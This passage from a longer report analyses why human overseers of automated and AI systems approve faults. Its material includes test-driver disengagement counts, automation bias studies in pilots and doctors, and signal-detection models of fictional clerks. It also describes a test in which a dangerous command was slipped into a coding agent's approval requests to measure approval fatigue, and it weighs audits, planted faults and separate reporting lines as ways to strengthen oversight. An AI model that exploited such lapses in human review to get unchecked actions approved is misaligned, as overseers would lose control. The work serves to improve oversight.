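California long required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report each "disengagement", meaning any time the self-driving mode switched off because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. According to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which published the reports every year, companies logged more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Outsiders often ranked the companies by how far their cars traveled between disengagements.

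Critics objected that such a ranking rewards companies whose drivers hold off on taking over. A driver may add an entry to the company's report by taking over at the first sign of trouble, but may avoid one by waiting to see whether the car recovers. Like the charge on every intervention described earlier, the count penalizes taking over, but the penalty falls first on the company's reputation, and the company then has a reason to pass it on to its drivers. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, a robotaxi company included in the ranking, published an essay called *The Disengagement Myth*, which argued that the figure was a poor guide to whether a car was ready for the public.

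Paul, the clerk who fears complaints, checks the same software as Ines but intervenes about a fifth as often. If the software were rated by how rarely clerks intervene, it would look about five times as good when Paul checks it as when Ines does.

A company's count of reported takeovers can fall because its cars have improved, its drivers wait longer, its routes have become easier, or its staff class fewer of the same takeovers as necessary for safety. The reports leave out the times a driver noticed a fault and let it go, so they can't separate these causes or show that any driver held back. Test drivers also had a strong reason to take over early after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

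On April 28, 2026, California adopted what it called its most comprehensive rules on automated vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). When the DMV proposed the rules, it said it would replace disengagement reports with more precise measures of events relevant to safety. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, these include system failures, hard braking and immobilized vehicles. Some provisions took effect immediately, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the state is phasing in others.

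The new measures should change what a company wants from its drivers. A driver who takes over early can slow gently, while one who waits until the last moment will often brake hard, so counting hard braking favors a lower threshold for taking over. Counting immobilized vehicles could raise the threshold for the car's own fallback, which is to stop in the road when uncertain. If those stops count against the company, its engineers have a reason to make the car keep going when it is less certain. Neither effect has had time to appear in the data.

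### Making people answer for accuracy

In laboratory studies, researchers can plant the faults themselves, so they know how many faults people missed. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through a simplified flight simulation. They had to steer, watch gauges and respond to events on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and gave instructions for responding to it. Skitka told those students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

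The aid gave no alert during six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. These are omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students made 3.9 commission errors on average by following it even though the gauges or map contradicted it. Both kinds of error count as misses here because the person lets a faulty output stand.

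The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%, so too much faith in it does not explain the result. The students with the aid also responded correctly to more events than those without it (89 of 100 against 84), so taking it away would have led to fewer correct responses.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then asked whether accountability would help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), students did a similar task, and some of them expected to have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for something narrower, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit.

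This fits a change in care better than a change in threshold. Skitka and colleagues traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and someone who has not looked at the gauge has no evidence to compare with a threshold. Commission errors are more ambiguous, because a student may follow a wrong instruction without checking, or may check, see the conflict and follow it anyway. Accountability could reduce either kind. Ruling out a lower threshold would also require knowing whether accountable students rejected more of the aid's correct instructions.

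The result did not fully hold for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with similar traps. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But in all groups, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already feel answerable for a flight, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Careful pilots may also be more likely to say they feel accountable. Employers can require a review, but they cannot impose the feeling of accountability that was associated with fewer errors in this study.

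### Shops where overriding lost money

So far, most of the trouble has come from people who intervene too little. Excessive intervention is common enough in retail to measure, using sales figures that show what an override earned or lost.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha describe an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven system's decisions about stock. Letting merchants override the system reduced profitability by nearly 6% on average, but overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing and hurt with older ones. That makes sense if the software learns from past sales, because a new product has little history and the merchant may know something that the data do not yet show.

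Discouraging all overrides would have raised the retailer's average profit but lost the useful overrides, while encouraging all of them would have done more harm. The merchants seem to have taken too little account of the specific product when deciding whether to override, rather than being too ready to override on every product. Bail judges who overrode an algorithm also did worse on average, though a minority did better. In their case, the difference was between individual judges.

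The invoice example shows the same cost without any lack of skill. If Ines lowered her cut-off from 0.97 to 0, she would catch 49 of the 50 faulty invoices but also hold half of the sound ones, and the company's cost would rise from 618 to about 996. That is nearly as bad as Paul's 1,132, though she would look far more vigilant than he does.

In *Believing in Analytics* (2023), Felipe Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied what makes managers accept or reject software's advice, using data from seven clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara. The software recommended price cuts, and managers could set a different price. Managers followed the software more often when it predicted that a product would sell out before the sale ended. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to managers being able to see stock and sales more easily than revenue. Two interventions that drew managers'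 attention to revenue increased both revenue and how often managers followed the software.

Managers of Zara's own stores departed from the recommendations more often when they had more prices to set, while franchise managers, if anything, departed from them less often. A heavy workload therefore does not always make people defer to the machine. Overriding it may be quicker for a manager who has a familiar rule of thumb. Franchise managers' different financial arrangements might explain the contrast, but they also differ from company managers in other ways.

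### Threshold, care or both

| People | Incentive or change | Threshold | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Company support and no-blame policies | Very high, but support hardly differed between those who landed and those who went around | Cannot tell, because the recalled approaches differed |
| Assembly workers | Quick help after a pull | Probably lower at Toyota than at Ford | Not measured |
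| Test drivers | A published count of takeovers | Could rise, but the reports omit faults that drivers let pass | Not measured |
| Students in the laboratory | Having to justify accuracy | Cannot tell without false alarms | Probably increased |
| Merchants and shop managers | Freedom to override; attention to revenue | Overrides became more or less common | Cannot tell, because managers may have changed their goal, not their effort |

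The factories provide the clearest evidence that operators changed their threshold for intervening, though the comparison there is the crudest. The best evidence that operators took greater care comes from students, who had no job to lose. In the shops, profits show whether the overrides were worth making, but not whether managers who overrode less had looked at the product more closely or had just stopped challenging the machine.

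Airlines could run the missing test of whether a no-blame policy makes crews readier to go around or better at judging their approaches. In the managers' survey, 91% said that their company had a program for analyzing flight data, so most airlines can measure every approach whether or not the crew goes around. An airline could introduce the policy at some bases a year before others, then count go-arounds from unstable approaches and go-arounds from stable ones with no other cause, such as an occupied runway. If both rose, crews had lowered their threshold, but if only go-arounds from unstable approaches rose, crews were probably judging their approaches better.

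## Whether overseers hold back or fail to see the error

Some pilots land from unstable approaches because they don't notice anything wrong. Similarly, the strongest alternative to the incentive account is that AI oversight fails mainly because people can't detect the faults, trust the system too much or get tired. If so, a manager who stopped punishing false alarms would see little change in how many faults get through.

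Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The person watching an agent is often also the person who wants the task finished. People who rely on such a system get less practice at the work and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper draws on other people's research and on users' reports.

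### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

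Approval fatigue sets in when a system asks for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests the company's programming agent makes before running a command. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

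An overseer under pressure also approves faulty outputs, so the three problems are easy to confuse.

| Cause | What the overseer does | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Lets the system's answer outweigh other evidence, or doesn't look for any | Learning how often the system is wrong |
| Approval fatigue | Stops examining the requests | Fewer requests, or a rest |
| Pressure | Notices a possible fault but expects trouble for stepping in | A lower private cost for false alarms |

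Fatigue mainly lowers sensitivity (d′), and pressure raises the threshold for disagreeing. Automation bias can do either. A radiologist who barely glances at the scan misses the evidence, while one who studies it and then defers to the machine has the evidence but requires more of it before disagreeing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, which corresponds to the second case.

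Anthropic's figures don't include how often its testers refused harmless commands, so they can't show which of these happened. Suppose the testers began by refusing 3% of harmless commands, the share of all requests that users refuse in ordinary use. Their d′ would then have been about 0.9. If they still refused 3% of harmless commands after 50 requests, their d′ had fallen to about 0.2, and they had almost stopped looking. If they refused only 0.5% by then, their d′ was still about 0.9 and only their threshold had risen.

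Fatigue seems more likely, since nobody had threatened the testers for refusing. But they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people usually are.

### Doctors who gave up correct answers

The best recent evidence that overseers fail to see the error comes from an experiment without any pressure from an employer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help.

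The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was correct on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half had to classify each sound on their own first and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this technique cognitive forcing, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help physicians catch the system's errors.

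The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. The researchers had expected judging first to help, but with only 24 people in each group, the gap may be due to chance. Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

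The physicians who answered before seeing the system's recommendation were about as accurate unaided at the end as at the beginning, so they had not become worse at hearing abnormal hearts. They lost accuracy when they changed correct answers to match wrong recommendations. Their confidence in their first answers began to fall before their trust in the system did.

Deferring made sense for anyone who believed the 96% figure. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and the system 96%, and their errors are independent, the system is right in about six of every seven disagreements, so the doctor should override it only when unusually sure. The physicians erred by continuing to believe the figure after it had stopped being true.

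In the last block, the physicians accepted 42% of the AI's wrong recommendations even though they faced no pressure from an employer. A hospital that removed every penalty for overriding AI could therefore still have overseers who let through many of the AI's errors. The experiment can't show how much worse the physicians would have done under such pressure.

d′ and c also can't be calculated for the last block, because every recommendation in it was wrong and a false alarm was impossible. The physicians were willing to override the system, at least at first. They scored only 81% when the system was right 90% of the time, so they must have rejected at least one in ten of its correct recommendations.

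### Teachers who could see the right mark

Heart sounds are hard to judge, so the physicians had some reason to doubt themselves. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a much easier task. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers randomly labeled the suggestion as coming from a colleague or an AI grading system, and asked teachers for their own mark.

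Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from AI. Their own marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark with the AI label, compared with 1.4 points when the label named a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the label's effect at 0.3 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no clear difference.

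The list revealed the fair mark, so the difficulty of the task can't explain why the label mattered. But most of the apparent deference to AI in this experiment was deference to any mark already written down. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers who thought a colleague had suggested it still ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark, or 1.9 points in the lenient version.

It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of its effect in the harsh version to teachers seeing the AI as more able. But they report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They asked about ability only after the teachers had given their marks, so some teachers may have been justifying those marks.

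Fear for their careers is an unlikely explanation, since the marks affected no real student and no head teacher was judging the teachers. Some teachers may have missed a fault in plain view because they read the list less carefully when they thought a machine had done the marking. Every suggestion was wrong, as with the last ten heart sounds, so the results contain no false alarms from which to calculate d′ or c.

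### Thresholds that move without a career at stake

Language models that act as overseers have no promotions at stake, but their thresholds can also change. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer accounts of an assistant's checks lowered the models' threshold for rejecting its recommendations.

Part of the cause was that, in the basic version, the overseer saw customer reviews without the names of the restaurants they described. In about 60% of the cases where models wrongly rejected a good recommendation, their stated reason was that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the names eliminated that reason and greatly reduced false alarms. With the longest accounts, for example, Google's Gemma model went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 30%.

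Even with the names, three of the five models rejected more good recommendations as the accounts grew longer. In many of their stated reasons, they counted a requirement as failed when no review had confirmed that the restaurant met it. If a company finds that its overseers have become stricter or more lenient, it should therefore check whether what their screens show has changed before blaming their managers.

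The models moved toward intervening too often, whereas pressure usually makes people intervene too rarely. The evidence of each error was also always on the screen, so the experiment can't show whether a long account would hide a subtler error.

### Looking less without trusting more

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. The researchers paid them 35 cents for each correct answer and gave them a chance, which rose with accuracy, to win another $20. They still made more mistakes than they would have made by copying the AI whenever it was confident. Aligning an overseer's incentives with the organization's doesn't correct an overseer who has misjudged their own ability.

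The same people also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the prediction was that it was certainly true than when the prediction favored neither answer. However, the reduced effort did not make them much worse at judging statements themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate people would have been using only their own information, both when they had seen the AI's prediction and when they had not. Seeing it lowered that accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated as less than 25% likely to be true, and made almost no difference on the others.

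Looking less can therefore be a sensible way to save time if the AI's confidence is justified. These participants saw an accurate probability for each statement and learned the right answer after giving their own. The physicians had only a single figure for the system's accuracy, and that figure soon became badly wrong. Overseers in most workplaces are probably more like the physicians, since nobody tells them at once whether they were right.

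### How pressure can stop people looking

The rival account treats inattention as a limit of the human mind, but people also choose how hard to look. Examining an output is worth the effort only if the overseer might act on what they find.

Suppose properly checking an invoice takes a clerk effort equivalent to a loss of 0.5. Ines's manager judges her by the company's costs. If she approved 1,000 invoices unread, she would lose 2,000 through her errors. Checking them reduces that to 618, saving about 1.4 per invoice, so she checks. Paul's manager forwards every supplier's complaint. Paul would lose 1,000 by approving everything unread and 709 by checking. Checking saves him only about 0.3 per invoice, less than the effort it takes, so he doesn't check.

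Paul would therefore do best to stop reading the invoices. His d′ would fall from 2 to 0, and a consultant who measured it might recommend training or a clearer screen. Neither would help much, because Paul can already recognize a duplicate when he looks. He would have a reason to look again if someone else dealt with the complaints.

Gaube and colleagues likewise list motivation, along with attention and training, among the factors that can make an overseer worse at detecting warning signs. The laboratory students who expected to justify their accuracy also overlooked fewer problems, so a change in incentives can improve vigilance. Mitchell and colleagues seem to agree that incentives matter, since they recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits from an approval.

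Hurried approvals could also make later faults harder to see, because developers often use people's approval to train AI systems or to judge how well they work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approvals given under pressure could have the same effect. The risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure it.

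### An experiment that would separate the causes

Records from real workplaces rarely show why people approve more. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by AI agents came to approve more of it while writing 28% fewer comments. The paper considers three explanations: reviewers had learned to trust the agents, had too much work, or had stopped inspecting the code closely out of habit. It favors habit, on the grounds that reviewers who had only gained trust would have kept inspecting as thoroughly as before.

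That argument isn't decisive, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and a reviewer who trusts an agent has good reason to spend less time on its work. Reviewers who noticed problems but didn't want to delay a release would also have approved more and written less. Reading the comments may not settle the question either, because *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found signs of habit in what code reviewers did but no matching decline in the language they used.

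In laboratory studies, researchers know where the faults are, but the participants seldom have a manager. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks with indirect measures of success. A better experiment would give participants both known faults to find and personal reasons to hold back, and vary each separately.

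In an experiment, participants could check invoices that an AI system had cleared, one in five of which would be faulty. The researchers would tell everyone that rate, because a person who believes faults are rare behaves like one who fears complaints. Half of the participants would see both copies of a duplicate invoice on the same screen, making the fault obvious. The other half would have to open an attachment to see the earlier copy.

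Within each half, the researchers would randomly decide whether holding a sound invoice cost a participant 1 point or 4. Paying a faulty one would always cost 4, and correct decisions would cost nothing. The best β is then 1 when false alarms are cheap and 4 when they are expensive. If d′ is 2 for obvious faults and 1 for buried ones, and pressure changes only the threshold, the formulas predict these results:

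| Cost of a false alarm | Measure | Obvious faults | Buried faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | d′ | 2 | 1 |
| | c | 0 | 0 |
| | Hit rate | 84% | 69% |
| | False alarm rate | 16% | 31% |
| 4 points | d′ | 2 | 1 |
| | c | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| | Hit rate | 62% | 19% |
| | False alarm rate | 5% | 3% |

If overseers simply fail to see errors, a heavier penalty for false alarms should change very little, and they should miss buried faults whether the penalty is light or heavy. If pressure stops them from looking as well as making them hold back, their sensitivity to faults (d′) should be lower when the penalty is heavy, especially for buried faults, which take more effort to find.

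In the table, the higher cost lowers the hit rate by 22 percentage points for obvious faults and 50 for buried ones, even though everyone looks just as carefully as before. An analyst who saw only the hit rates might wrongly conclude that people under pressure had stopped opening the attachments.

The researchers should also record which attachments people open. Someone who pays the duplicate without opening the earlier copy has not compared the two, but someone who opened it may have misread it or held back. Comparing the start and end of each session would help identify fatigue, which should lower d′ over time, whereas a threshold raised to avoid false alarms should be high from early on.

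*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which tests when language models act, suggests a refinement. It scores each question by the strength of the evidence and plots how often a model acts at each score. A steeper curve means greater sensitivity, and the threshold is the score at which the model starts to act more often than not. The invoices could likewise range from slightly odd to obviously duplicated.

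If one person checks 100 invoices, 20 of them faulty, the estimate of that person's d′ has a margin of error of about 0.7 either way. With fifty people in each of the four groups, the margin for a group's average would fall to about 0.1, or somewhat more if people differ widely in skill.

Points are a weak substitute for an angry manager, so a second version could report every false alarm to someone who decides which participants to rehire. Almog's experiment with Upwork freelancers used a similar arrangement. Penalizing some staff more heavily for research would be hard to justify in a real workplace. An employer could instead reduce the burden on a randomly chosen half, for example by having someone else take the suppliers' calls, and plant the same known faults in both groups' work.

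## Safeguards that keep the intervention threshold where it should be

Paul, the clerk who fears suppliers' complaints, catches 45% of the faulty invoices he checks. With the same skill and a lower threshold for intervening, he would catch 85%. His employer could change the consequences he faces for errors, take some decisions away from him or give him a different boss. It also needs to count the faulty invoices he lets through, because without that count nobody can tell whether a safeguard works.

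### Lowering the private cost of a false alarm

Paul loses 10 when he holds a sound invoice and 20 when he pays a faulty one, so his β is 9.5. If the company cuts his loss for holding a sound invoice to 1 and leaves the other unchanged, his β becomes (950/50) × (1/20), or 0.95. This is the same β as that of Ines, the clerk whose manager judges her by the company's own costs. The table shows the effect of smaller and larger cuts on a batch of 1,000 invoices, 50 of them faulty.

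| Paul's cost for a false alarm | β | Faulty invoices held | Sound invoices held | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 45% | 1.7% | 1,132 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 59% | 3.8% | 897 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 85% | 16.5% | 618 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 99% | 57% | 1,113 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1,900 |

Halving Paul's cost removes almost half of the avoidable loss, so a partial reform is worth having. But the company loses 2 on every sound invoice he holds, however little he minds holding it. If his cost falls to 0.1, he holds so many sound invoices that the company is barely better off than when he was afraid.

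Too much protection can also stop Paul from reading the invoices. As before, suppose checking an invoice properly takes effort worth 0.5. If he loses 1 for each false alarm, checking reduces his loss by about 0.64 per invoice compared with holding everything unread, so he checks. If he loses only 0.1, holding the whole batch unread loses him 95 in total, and checking is no longer worth the effort.

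The company could reach the same β of 0.95 by raising Paul's penalty for a miss from 20 to 200. His threshold would be the same, but he could expect to lose about 3,090 on each batch instead of 309. He would have a strong reason to hide his misses or look for another job.

To make a false alarm less damaging to the overseer who raises it, managers have to judge an intervention by what the overseer knew at the time. The company does best if its clerks hold even invoices with a one in eight chance of being faulty, and seven out of eight of those holds will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who judges by results will therefore criticize seven good decisions for every one they praise.

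Judging by the evidence requires a record of it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, publishes an audit toolkit. The toolkit's *Human review* calls for organizations to log each override and the reviewer's reasons. Logging only overrides makes intervening more work, as the forms described earlier do. If clerks had to write an equally long note whether or not they held an invoice, the effort would no longer discourage them from holding it. Elsewhere, the toolkit comes close to this by calling for organizations to log human review decisions in general and what the reviewer considered.

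Protection for good-faith stops should not depend on how well the overseer explains them, since experts often struggle to put their doubts into words. A workable rule might protect every stop except those made without looking at the case or with an ulterior motive.

After a failure, EDPS wants investigators to ask why a controller faced an unmanageable number of alerts, rather than why the controller didn't stop the accident. This is fair to the controller, but it mainly reduces blame for misses. If Paul's company halved his penalty for a miss and kept forwarding the complaints, his β would rise to 19 and he would catch only 32% of the faults. Protection from blame has to cover needless stops at least as well as missed faults.

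The evidence for protecting overseers from blame is indirect. Kentucky's bail judges seemed to respond to such protection, but airlines' no-blame policies probably matter less, since few pilots feared punishment. An employer should find out whether its overseers fear blame before spending much on reassuring them.

### A pause that someone can undo

Overseers will usually want less evidence for a short pause than for a full halt, and they should, because a pause harms the organization less. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, with an agreed period for using it while developers fix the AI system. A needless stop does much less harm to a hospital that can switch to manual review for an afternoon than to one that has to close the service.

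The pause also gives a colleague time to examine the invoice and pool observations with Paul, which would raise their joint d′.

But someone has to respond to each pause. If the downside of pausing is so small that the best β is 0.095, a clerk should pause about 590 of every 1,000 invoices. At two minutes each, that takes almost 20 hours of a colleague's time. If the pause expires when nobody is free, a faulty invoice still goes out, only an hour later. Pausing can also be unsafe, as it is for an automated car in a fast lane.

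### Mandatory triggers

An organization can set the threshold itself by requiring overseers to stop the system whenever the evidence reaches a certain strength. Overseers then have little to explain, because they were following a rule.

Limiting such rules to the clearest cases usually adds little, because a reluctant overseer tends to stop those anyway. A rule that held every invoice above 3 on the suspicion scale would change nothing for Paul, who already holds everything above 2.13. Lowering the trigger to 1.5 would raise his catch rate to 69% and cut the company's cost from 1,132 to 744. It would also hold about 98 of every 1,000 invoices, nearly two-thirds of them sound. A high trigger is still useful for overseers who have stopped looking, or who, like Nora, may never get credit for being right.

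That calculation assumes that the rule can measure suspicion as well as Paul can. A real rule has to use recorded facts, such as two invoices for the same amount within a month. Suppose those facts alone give a d′ of 1. To catch 85% of the faults, the rule would have to stop 531 of every 1,000 invoices, including about half of the sound ones. Staff who face that many alerts may start clearing them without reading them, which is why EDPS wants auditors to check for alert fatigue.

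Hospitals found that written criteria help, but staff often failed to call for help even when a patient met them. A trigger that stops the system automatically avoids that problem. EDPS would like systems to hand difficult cases to a person. For example, a welfare system could alert an official when someone's income records conflict with what they declared. EDPS also warns that systems often can't detect cases they can't handle. A clerk who assumes a case is fine because there was no alert may then let through unusual faults that the rule doesn't cover.

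### Letting either of two people stop it

Under the "four-eyes principle", a second person reviews an important decision. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second person sees the first one's decision, from parallel review, where neither sees the other's.

Whether one reviewer can act alone matters more than how many reviewers there are. Suppose two clerks like Paul review the same invoices in parallel and their errors are independent. If either can hold an invoice, they catch 70% of the faults between them, and the company's cost falls to about 670, not counting the second clerk's pay. If both must agree to a hold, they catch only 20%. Requiring sign-off for overrides works like requiring both clerks to agree, although managers may describe it as an extra safeguard.

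Real errors are rarely independent. Two clerks may miss the same subtle overcharge, and in a sequential review the second may trust the first one's approval. Each may also take less care, knowing that the other is checking too.

### Who the overseer answers to

Much of what an overseer personally stands to lose depends on whoever writes their appraisal. A manager whose bonus depends on throughput will notice every stop, while the harm from a missed fault may fall on another department. Moving the overseer to a different reporting line changes both penalties in the formula for β.

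Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen without that separation. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. EDPS believes these staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, so it attributes the failure to their intentions, which management had shaped.

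The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines set out in their job descriptions. Contract work can undermine that independence. McClune (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that senior staff whom companies let go now often supervise the replacement software as contractors. She gives no figures for how common this is, but a contractor whose renewal depends on the team running the software has a reason not to interrupt it.

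An outsider knows less about the work, which is the usual objection, but the company can lose quite a lot of expertise before it does worse. An independent clerk who used the company's own costs would do about as well as Paul even with a d′ of only 1.1, little more than half of Paul's. But the clerk would hold about 330 invoices in every 1,000, compared with Paul's 38, so the payments team would complain bitterly and might well get the reform reversed.

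Independent overseers achieve little without the power to change decisions. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

A new reporting line may also leave the overseer's loyalties unchanged. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. According to the EDPS summary, participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the biased one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer who identifies with the company may protect its output regardless of who manages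 them. Laux proposes fixed terms or rotation for overseers. This would weaken such loyalties, but each rotation also removes someone who has learned how the system fails.

We have little direct evidence on how well separation works. Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses are the closest example, but their hospitals changed several other things at the same time.

### Auditing the cases that overseers leave alone

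To find a clerk's misses, the company has to recheck a random sample of the invoices the clerk paid. The auditor should not know what the clerk decided, so the sample should also include some held invoices.

The company would need to audit roughly 800 paid invoices each from Paul and Ines to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them this way. An audit of that size would put Paul's catch rate somewhere between 37% and 58%.

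EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This finds more faults, but the company must then adjust the totals. If it audits all 100 foreign invoices and 100 of the 900 domestic ones, each domestic fault it finds should be counted as nine. Without that correction, the clerk's estimated fault rate will be distorted by how heavily the company sampled each group.

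EDPS also points out that sampling finds errors after the decision has taken effect, and that it helps people outside the sample only if someone uses the findings to correct the system. It wants regular external audits of both the system's accuracy and how people use it. One such audit, of Spain's domestic violence risk assessment system Viogén, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure isn't enough to judge whether officers deferred too much, because it doesn't measure how often the recommendation was right.

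### Planting known faults

Airport security already uses seeded faults through a system called Threat Image Projection. It inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends similar methods for people who oversee AI but gives no figures on how well they work.

Suppose Paul's company plants 200 faults and he catches 90 of them, or 45%. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 38% to 52%. If his false alarm rate, the share of genuine invoices he holds, is 1.7%, his d′ is between about 1.8 and 2.2 and his c between about 1.0 and 1.2. The true ranges are slightly wider because the false alarm rate is also an estimate. The company can still be confident that Paul's problem is his threshold, since Ines has a similar d′ and a c close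 to 0.

Smaller tests are much less informative. If Paul caught 9 of 20 planted faults, the interval would run from roughly 26% to 66%. Even with 200 planted faults in each period, a change of less than about 10 points between two periods could easily be chance. If one invoice in every 100 contains a planted fault and Paul checks 200 invoices a day, collecting 200 results takes 100 working days.

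Planting faults more often changes the behavior the company wants to measure. If the company plants as many faults as occur naturally, and missing a planted fault is as bad for Paul as missing a real one, he faces twice as many faults. His β falls to 4.75 and he catches 59% of them instead of 45%. The company may welcome this, especially with an AI system that rarely fails, but it should not assume that the improvement will continue after the planting stops.

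The measure becomes unreliable when overseers recognize the plants. If Paul recognizes 30% of them and catches the rest at his usual rate, his measured catch rate is about 62%, and his d′ appears to rise to 2.4. He may recognize a plant because its reference number is odd or because the same few examples keep coming back. Once he recognizes one, he knows that no supplier will complain, so the test no longer measures what he does under pressure.

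The best planted errors are therefore probably copies of real past errors with the details changed. Someone also has to intercept any that slip through before money leaves the account. Comparing the results with the random audit would show whether the planted errors are too easy to catch. If Paul catches 80% of them but the audit suggests he catches about half of the real errors, the company should rely on the audit's estimate.

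The ICO lists a related option, a "mystery shopping" exercise that gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Such exercises could test reviewers' willingness to intervene as well as their skill if the misleading case came with the usual deadline and pressure from an impatient colleague.

### Why quotas for overrides backfire

A company that finds its clerks too compliant may be tempted to require a minimum number of overrides. Suppose it tells Paul to hold 20% of invoices, about the same share as Ines holds. He could comply by lowering his threshold, but he still fears complaints, so he might instead hold the 38 he would have held anyway and add 162 from suppliers who never complain.

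If those extra invoices are no more likely to be faulty than the others he would have paid, he catches about 27 of the 50 faults, compared with Ines's 42. The company's cost rises to about 1,260, so the quota leaves it worse off than before, even though the override statistics would look the same as Ines's.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these safeguards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. It divides the duties between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it.

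*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

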